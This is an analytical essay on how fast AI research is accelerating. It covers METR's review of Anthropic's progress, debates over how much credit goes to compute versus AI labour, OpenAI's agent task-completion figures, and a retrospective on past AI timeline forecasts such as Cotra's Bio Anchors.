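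The baseline matters just as much. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the index rose 10 points a year in that period but a more typical rate was 13, a recent rate of 19 would be 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate but only about 1.5 times the typical one. This may be why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. The baseline also matters for the policy threshold, which uses the fastest sustained earlier rate, not the average.

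Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Brinsa reports that METR took one leading indicator from the private risk report and calculated an acceleration of 1.97. Because that estimate is so close to two and the baseline is uncertain, an assessment could easily reach either conclusion about whether the threshold was crossed.

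The index may also exaggerate progress because it covers tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, and automated research may help most where success is easy to score. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

Taken at face value, a 1.9-fold acceleration requires methods to improve much faster than before. In the earlier worked example, effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, fivefold from training compute and threefold from efficiency. Growing 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale means growing about 170-fold a year. If training compute still grows fivefold, efficiency has to grow about 34-fold, which is 3.2 times its old logarithmic rate. These round numbers aren't Anthropic's, but whenever compute growth stays the same, doubling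 the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve more than twice as fast. Either Anthropic's way of finding methods has changed dramatically, or part of the rise in the index reflects training for checkable tasks, and both may well be true.

Informal staff polls on the company's Slack give even larger numbers. Employees using the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain isn't a speed-up of the whole company. The second reason would apply even if every answer were accurate. With the earlier weights, 12 times the labour would raise research effort 3.9-fold under Cobb-Douglas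 and only twofold with an elasticity of 0.5.

### Who gets the credit for extra experiments?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand experiment compute as AI made its researchers more productive. If Anthropic did so, part of the 80% that METR attributes to AI should be attributed to compute instead.

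The argument uses Greenblatt's version of the Cobb-Douglas model:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. They now have more ideas ready to test, so each extra unit of experiment compute is worth more than before:

value of one more unit of compute ∝ (labour / experiment compute)^0.55

When labour rises K-fold, this value rises by K^0.55. If the price of compute stays constant, the laboratory should keep adding compute until the ratio of labour to compute returns to its old level, which means expanding compute K-fold as well. Progress then speeds up by

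K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. METR's 80% therefore splits into 44% for AI (0.80 × 0.55) and 36% for experiment compute (0.80 × 0.45). The remaining 20% still comes from other causes.

For example, if AI doubles researchers' output and the company doubles its experiment compute, research goes twice as fast. If compute stayed the same, doubling researchers' output would make research 1.46 times as fast, and their output would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace.

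Interviews with Anthropic's staff fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as saying that people can now try ten ideas and see what works. Another says that code no longer holds them back, only ideas and compute. METR found that experiment compute wasn't a major bottleneck, but that may be because Anthropic kept adding more.

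The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. Anthropic has to buy the extra chips or take them from training runs and paying customers, and it would give up the least valuable uses first. If each additional unit costs more than the last, the company will expand experiments less, and AI will account for more of the gain. The table extends the model to rising prices. The middle column gives AI's share of the gain that labour and compute produce together, and the last column multiplies that share by METR's 80%.

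| Price of an extra unit each time compute doubles | Growth in experiment compute if AI doubles labour | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of all acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0× | 55% | 44% |
| Rises 1.5-fold | 1.4× | 72% | 57% |
| Rises 2-fold | 1.3× | 78% | 62% |
| Rises 4-fold | 1.2× | 85% | 68% |
| No extra compute at any price | 1.0× | 100% | 80% |

According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The 80% seems to be a share of the joint gain, since the table gives AI 80% of that gain when the price rises about 2.4-fold. AI's share of all acceleration would then be 64%, still below METR's estimate. But a moderately rising price is enough to lift that share above half, so Tadepalli's headline figure of less than 50% is less secure than his general point.

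Labour and compute may also be harder to substitute for each other than Cobb-Douglas assumes. If extra ideas are nearly useless without experiments, the laboratory will buy more compute even at a high price. In that case, AI's share stays below 75% by Tadepalli's figures, even when the price rises fourfold with each doubling.

Another objection is that Anthropic may not have been able to move its compute quickly. Tadepalli replies that for AI to earn 80%, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment even after a full year. He finds that hard to believe, because how to divide up compute is among the most important decisions a laboratory makes. His reply is persuasive for chips the company already had, but buying more can take longer.

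The result also depends on the weights. If labour's weight were 0.9 instead of 0.55, AI's share of the total credit would be 72%. But Barlark reports that Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates in which staff cost less than experiment compute, which suggests that labour's weight is well below 0.9. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes two-thirds of research spending, and if so, AI's share would fall to 27%.

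Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's actual experiment compute and infers its growth from the company's incentives. The total may have risen for unrelated reasons, such as new data centres or higher revenue. It had presumably been growing before October 2025 too, so only growth above the old trend can explain an acceleration. Yearly figures for experiment compute would settle much of the dispute.

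Even with that figure, people could divide the credit in two ways. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because of AI assistance, then neither gain would have happened without the assistance, and AI caused the whole 80%. The 44% is more useful for predicting what would happen if experiment compute couldn't grow. Tadepalli draws this conclusion too, and says his result favours regulations that restrict compute for research.

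### What a doubling says about bottlenecks

Two weeks before Tadepalli's post, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) used the same assessment to test the economic models. Some economists hold a strong bottleneck view, on which faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. Davidson thinks that additional labour has already sped Anthropic up roughly twofold without faster compute growth, and that this rules out the strong view.

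The table shows how much research labour must increase to double research effort, according to the CES function with the same weights as before and compute held fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed to double research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 11× |
| 0.7 | 4.3× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.5× |

If the elasticity is 0.5, labour alone could have doubled the pace of improvement in methods only if researchers have become about 11 times as productive. That is close to the answers in the Slack polls that METR distrusts, so someone who dismisses those polls should also doubt an elasticity of 0.5. If methods improved more than three times as fast, as the calculation from the index implied, an elasticity of 0.5 would be impossible, because labour alone could then make them improve at most 2.2 times as fast.

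All of this assumes Davidson is right that only the growth of labour has accelerated, not that of compute. But METR's public finding concerns training compute, not experiment compute. If Tadepalli is right and experiment compute grew in step with labour, research effort would have doubled at any elasticity, even zero, and the doubling would not be evidence about bottlenecks. The missing figure for experiment compute therefore matters for forecasts as well as for assigning credit.

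Davidson breaks the self-feeding loop into three stages: more capable models add research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He has become much more optimistic about the strength of the first stage. His view of the second has changed only slightly, because compute could become a bottleneck later and some methods may emerge only in larger training runs. He thinks the third is a little stronger than before, since reinforcement learning may have made progress easier for a given amount of effort.

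These changes partly depend on one another. If AI assistance explains less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR believes, something else must explain more of it. Each unit of research effort may have become more productive. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before. He is still undecided about whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

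### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's figures cover daily research work rather than benchmark scores. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but the company cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as quickly as these measures.

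The second report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of 18 November 2026, gives success rates for agents working without human help. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

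The rates vary a lot with the kind of work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that, between August and October, the rate was 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The table gives figures for some narrower tasks, including some from the Russian technology site iXBT (2026).

| Task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
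| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

An agent that succeeds less than half the time can still save time, depending on how long people spend instructing it and checking its work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, instructing and checking the agent takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task whenever the agent fails. At March's success rate of 23%, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or 2.8 hours, which saves almost nothing. At October's 46%, it is 2.1 hours, so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast. If instructions and checking take a full hour, the agent would have slowed the researcher down in March and made the work only about 1.15 times as fast in October. The gain may depend as much on how easily people can spot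 mistakes as on the success rate, and OpenAI's staff say that work that looks finished often needs substantial correction.

Researchers can also run several agents at once. Agent time per researcher rose from about 4 hours a day in May to about 46 hours a day in October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) and iXBT. By October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that this use has recently doubled about every month.

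That elevenfold rise measures how much the agents run, and much of the extra activity may go into failed attempts or experiments of little value. OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows a much smaller change. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and models, but the first is only 17% higher, far less than double.

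OpenAI asked staff in a survey what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents, which avoids asking how much faster they feel. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. iXBT reports 101 respondents.

These answers imply a much smaller benefit than the Slack polls at Anthropic. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as much as the full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answer about compute implies a productivity gain of only 1.3 times, since that is the gain that giving up 30% of compute would cancel out under the same Cobb-Douglas model. Both answers would imply the same gain if the weight on compute were about 0.59, close to Ho and Whitfill's guess of two-thirds.

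The questions were hypothetical, and staff might find it easier to imagine losing chips or colleagues than to judge the consequences. Respondents may also have assumed that they could fall back on older agents, in which case their answers understate what AI contributes. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, which suggests that they value the newest models highly.

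People still supply most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change, Infobae reports. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last much longer.

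Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks evidence of this kind should replace benchmark trends in forecasts. In September, before METR's assessment, he argued that OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks were flat. The later figures are evidence against that, at least for March to October, though changes in what people delegate could explain part of the rise. His newer argument, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that the length of real tasks agents can complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted by METR's time-horizon trend or the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress.

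Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. A program has to score the results, so benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than ordinary work, where goals are vague and code depends on other people's systems. His criticism is strong against forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job people can safely hand to an agent. It is weaker against METR's finding about Anthropic, because that finding is about how fast scores are rising, and METR limits it to well-specified tasks. Naam uses little Anthropic data, because the company hasn't published task records as detailed as OpenAI's.

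OpenAI has since offered another measure that avoids some of these problems. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, it published how the perplexity of its base models (how badly they predict text) has changed over time, and suggested using perplexity to track progress. Perplexity doesn't depend on whether a task has a checkable answer. But base models haven't yet been through post-training, so the measure would miss any acceleration that comes from reinforcement learning.

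## The record of forecasts that held methods fixed

The laboratories' records cover only a few months of AI-assisted research. Older forecasts allow a longer test. Every forecaster had to assume something about future methods, and we can compare some of those assumptions with what happened.

The earliest forecasters predicted when human-level machines would arrive mainly from hardware trends. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that strong AI would arrive around 2010, as Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Moravec estimated how much calculation a brain performs and extended the growth of computing power until machines would match it. No program came close to strong AI in 2010. One likely reason is that he estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, while training a modern model takes far more calculation than running it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil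 used similar trends in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but he forecast software progress separately. He expected machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029, after scientists had worked out the brain's methods by scanning it. Developers have since produced fluent conversation by training models on text instead, a method no one could have predicted from hardware trends.

### From a brain to a training run

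Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called "Bio Anchors", was a much more careful attempt. She wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train such a model. To answer that, she needed to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and how quickly affordable effective compute would grow.

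As Epoch AI explains in a 2022 guide to the report, most of the weight went to estimates that start from the brain's processing speed:

training compute = operations per subjective second × number of examples × seconds per example

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. The number of examples is calculated from the model's size, using measured relationships between size and data. The last term is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. This is immediate when the task is predicting the next word, but might take months when the task is running a company.

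In round numbers, a model that uses 10^16 operations per subjective second, with 10^14 examples and a horizon of 100 seconds, needs 10^32 operations. Lengthening the horizon to 10^7 seconds, or about four months, raises the total to 10^37, which is 100,000 times as many.

Cotra combined three such estimates with others based on biology. The lifetime anchor counts the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons, treating the average ancestor as a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

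| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of these too low | – | 10% |

For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

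Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post that introduced her report, she warned that many of the inputs were uncertain. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she put her original median at about 2050.

### One rate, fifteen years

Cotra assumed that methods would improve, but slowly. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any of the other three main parts. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also used a colleague's reading of Grace's older survey, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

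Cotra chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's for two reasons. First, researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Second, such a model might need advances in several partly separate skills, such as vision, language and movement. Both reasons were sensible, but she acknowledged that others might adjust the rate in the opposite direction.

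Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from underestimating how fast algorithmic efficiency would improve. Cotra assumed a gain of about 30% a year, but the actual gain was about 200%, or a threefold improvement each year. He thinks AlexNet was a misleading target because it was easy to match, and that efficiency improves faster on harder tasks, as Erdil and Besiroglu found with ImageNet.

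Nobody can score Cotra's median forecast of 2050 yet. Alexander compares it with current opinion, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but that opinion could also be wrong. The forecast's inputs are easier to score because they describe years that have already passed. Alexander says Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, at a time when few people expected such large data centres.

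His figures also show how much of the error came from methods. Effective compute was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year but actually grew 10.7-fold, with 3.6-fold coming from compute and threefold from efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, the error in efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. However, the rates that Epoch AI lists for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year. Compared with those rates, efficiency accounts for 56% of the gap, and the rest is due to compute growing faster than Cotra assumed. Methods were the largest source of error in both comparisons, but the compute forecast looks less accurate in the second.

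We can estimate how far the wrong rate moved the date by treating Cotra's median as a fixed amount of effective compute that developers reach in 2052. Her rates for prices, spending and methods put that target about 10.6 orders of magnitude above the 2025 level. If efficiency improves faster, developers cover the distance sooner. They also start closer to the target, because the requirement was for 2020 methods and the extra gains from 2020 to 2025 count as well. If *a* is the natural logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain, then

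years after 2025 = (24.3 − 5 × (a − 0.28)) / (0.62 + a)

Here 24.3 is the distance to the target in natural logarithms, 0.28 is Cotra's assumed growth in efficiency, and 0.62 is the combined growth from prices and spending.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Cotra's assumption | 2052 |
| 1.7× | AlexNet rate, unadjusted | 2045 |
| 3× | Alexander | 2037 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2032 |
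| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2030 |

Changing one input from 1.3 to 3 brings the median forward by 15 years. Even the unadjusted AlexNet rate would have left the median in the mid-2040s, so Cotra's decision to slow that rate explains less than half of the shift.

These dates are rough. If spending reached its ceiling in 2041, there was less growth between 2025 and 2052 than the formula assumes, and threefold annual progress would bring the median to 2034 or 2035. But at that rate, methods would improve about 100 million-fold between 2020 and 2037. If the caps on efficiency rule that out, the median would be later.

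A more detailed recalculation gives a similar answer. Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. Alexander cites an update of Davidson's model and reports that Epoch AI's figures bring the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward to 2030. The newer growth rates for compute and methods explain only part of the shift, moving full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest comes from a much lower estimate of the compute that full automation requires, which relies on a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

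The anchors mattered less than critics expected. Alexander says that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that Cotra's complicated forecasting model depended on one or two inputs and that she had spent her effort on the wrong ones. He was mainly worried about Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly.

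Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, later argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges. Varying the rate from 1.7-fold to tenfold a year moves the median in the table above from 2045 to 2030. A formal test of such ranges would have shown how much the forecast depended on the part of the model that had received the least work.

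### Could any compute requirement have worked?

Correcting the rate helps only if the original requirement really described 2020 methods. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Alexander highlights in *Open Thread 422*, doubts that it did. Cotra judged artificial systems to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She compared, among other things, dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a 2017 graphics chip with the brain's. Most of these comparisons did not involve machine learning methods, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

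If so, the starting year for progress in methods is arbitrary. Moving it by 20 years changes the requirement 256-fold if efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, and about 3.5 billion-fold if it triples every year. The faster methods improve, the more sensitive the model is to a starting year that Cotra's evidence couldn't establish.

Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach of dating AGI by comparing computers with brains in 2021. He argued that the two use resources so differently that a brain's consumption is a poor guide to what a computer would need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, developers would reach AGI by methods that nobody yet knew, so the compute required by 2020 methods was almost no help in predicting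 the date. He accepted at most that such a calculation might give a soft upper bound, because if the known route was going to take until the 2050s, people would look for a quicker one and probably find it.

Cotra had partly anticipated this. She thought her model underestimated the probability of transformative AI over long periods, because researchers would by then have found ways to build it other than scaling up 2020 methods.

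People disagree about whether such a path has appeared. Alexander thinks it hasn't, because progress still follows effective compute fairly smoothly, and he considers the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 a modest bend in the curve. Others think reasoning models are just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 seems to have used only a few times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. If current opinion is a guide, Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra. But Cotra gave a rate that people could check and find to be wrong, and Yudkowsky's argument didn't include one.

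Another reply to the retrospective is that the assumed rate of progress in methods may not have determined the forecast at all. On this view, a median around 2050 was respectable in 2020, and if the efficiency estimate had been higher, Cotra might have adjusted something else to keep that date without noticing she was doing so. Her 2022 update offers some support. She shortened her median to 2040 by changing about five things, none of which was simply a faster rate of progress in methods, and she attributed the changes largely to reflection and conversation rather than new events.

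Alexander answers that Cotra had almost no freedom in choosing this rate, because Hernandez and Brown had published the only study of the kind she needed. That is a good defence of the rate but not of every other input. The suspicion is nearly impossible to test, as the person who raised it acknowledges. But it limits what the recalculation can establish, because the table gives the dates that Cotra's model implies at other rates, and she might not have published those dates.

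### When the compute trend was the weak part

Forecasters can also go wrong by trusting the hardware curve too much. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year. The figure described past growth, but readers could easily project it forward.

Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued in 2022 that the trend couldn't last because of cost, chip supply and the difficulty of engineering such large systems. A simple calculation supports them. At 11.5-fold a year, compute would grow about 300 million-fold between 2018 and 2026. If a training run cost $1 million in 2018 and each dollar bought 35% more compute every year, a run that kept up with the trend would cost about $29 trillion in 2026, roughly the yearly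 output of the American economy.

Epoch AI later found that OpenAI's estimate of compute growth had been too high and that the trend may already have been breaking down when OpenAI published it. If compute grows fivefold a year, as in the earlier worked example, it rises about 390,000-fold in eight years. Extending OpenAI's trend over the same period would have overstated that increase by a factor of about 800.

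A forecaster who made that mistake and also ignored better methods might still have looked well calibrated. She would have predicted that effective compute would grow 11.5-fold a year, while fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency multiply to 15-fold. After eight years, her forecast of effective compute would be too low by a factor of about eight, but her forecast of compute alone would be off by a factor of 800. A forecast of capabilities can therefore come close even when both of its inputs are badly wrong, and forecasters relying on it would have no warning if one of the errors later disappeared.

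### Extending results instead of inputs

Many forecasters now extrapolate a measure of what AI can do instead of estimating the brain's computing power and the rate of algorithmic progress. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That trend already includes the effect of better methods, so forecasters don't need to estimate it separately.

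Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much of the curve comes from methods. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a 1% increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute. From the growth in the horizon and in compute, they infer that methods improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly twofold to 37-fold.

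With those central figures, a seven-month doubling time requires effective compute to grow almost 14-fold a year, which is 3.9-fold from compute multiplied by 3.5-fold from methods. The table shows how the doubling time would change with either growth rate.

| What happens to growth | Months for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| Compute and methods continue as before | 7.0 |
| Compute continues, methods stop improving | 13.5 |
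| Compute growth halves, methods continue | 9.4 |
| Growth in both halves | 14.0 |
| Compute continues, methods improve twice as fast | 4.7 |

"Halves" and "twice as fast" refer to logarithmic growth rates. By these figures, someone who projected the horizon from compute alone would have expected it to double about half as often as it did. Extrapolating the simple trend was much more accurate because the trend already included the contribution of methods.

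For the same reason, nothing in the trend indicated beforehand that the pace would change. Alexander notes a bend in it around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and the horizon has since doubled roughly every four or five months. The horizon takes 52 months to grow from one hour to a working month of 167 hours if it doubles every seven months, and 33 months if it doubles every four and a half. The faster pace is about what the table gives for methods improving twice as fast, but the trend alone can't show whether faster improvement in methods caused it.

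### Putting compute and AI assistance back in

A slowdown in compute growth would delay progress. Whitfill and colleagues forecast a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, based on OpenAI's spending projections. They reconstructed the company's past spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, converted dollars into operations, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at their past rate. In their projection, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and then slows.

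The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the work toward them falls after progress slows. The same one-month horizon arrives seven years late, rather than four, if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. For example, if progress runs at normal speed for three years and then at half speed, a milestone that was four years away arrives one year late, while one that was seven years away arrives four years late.

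The most important assumption is that compute will keep lengthening the horizon at the same rate. For the two model families, a single slope explains about 91% of the variation in time horizons within each group of results, and 95% after adjusting for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. But the largest models fall slightly below the line. When Whitfill and colleagues allow for diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. Evidence from only two families makes it hard to choose between those figures.

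With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year and leaves out AI assistants. If assistants made research labour grow much faster, as the recent evidence from Anthropic suggests they might, progress would depend less on compute growth.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, includes this effect in the model behind its 2026 forecasts. The model relates the time horizon to effective compute rather than to the date. How fast software improves depends on experiment compute, coding labour and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. As AI systems improve, they take over more of the coding and then more of the choice of experiments, which speeds up the next round of software improvements.

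Suppose that methods supply just under half of the growth in the seven-month trend, and that AI assistance makes methods improve 10% faster each time the horizon doubles. With this loop, the horizon grows from one hour to a working month in 44 months instead of 52. The first doubling takes seven months and the seventh takes about five. The early part of the curve would be indistinguishable from an ordinary trend, since the second doubling comes only about ten days sooner than it otherwise would.

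The forecaster now has to estimate AI uplift, which trials and surveys have measured badly, and the bottleneck from experiment compute, which economists dispute. The AI Futures model also needs a horizon at which AI could take over research work. Alexander reports the group's guess as between a few weeks and a few months, and warns that the equivalent figure on METR's graph might look very different. An explicit model of this kind can easily miss by more than a straight-line forecast does, but people can later check each input separately, as they did with Cotra's.

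Neither kind of forecast deals well with skills that AI doesn't yet have. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, objected to forecasts that extrapolate progress on tasks AI can already do to predict when work in general will be automated. Abilities that come easily to people, such as handling objects or staying on course through a long project, can be very hard for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, after the same Moravec. A trend in software tasks is little help in predicting when those abilities will arrive.

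Suppose a job needs ten skills and AI is improving steadily at eight of them. The date when AI could do the whole job depends on the other two, for which there may be no curve to extend, even if extending the average of the eight might suggest two years. A missing skill can also appear quickly once somebody finds a suitable method, as step-by-step reasoning did, so the range of possible dates widens in both directions.

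Epoch AI is similarly cautious about its interactive forecasting model, a successor to Cotra's with separate settings for investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and required compute. Epoch AI presents the results as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation might predict.
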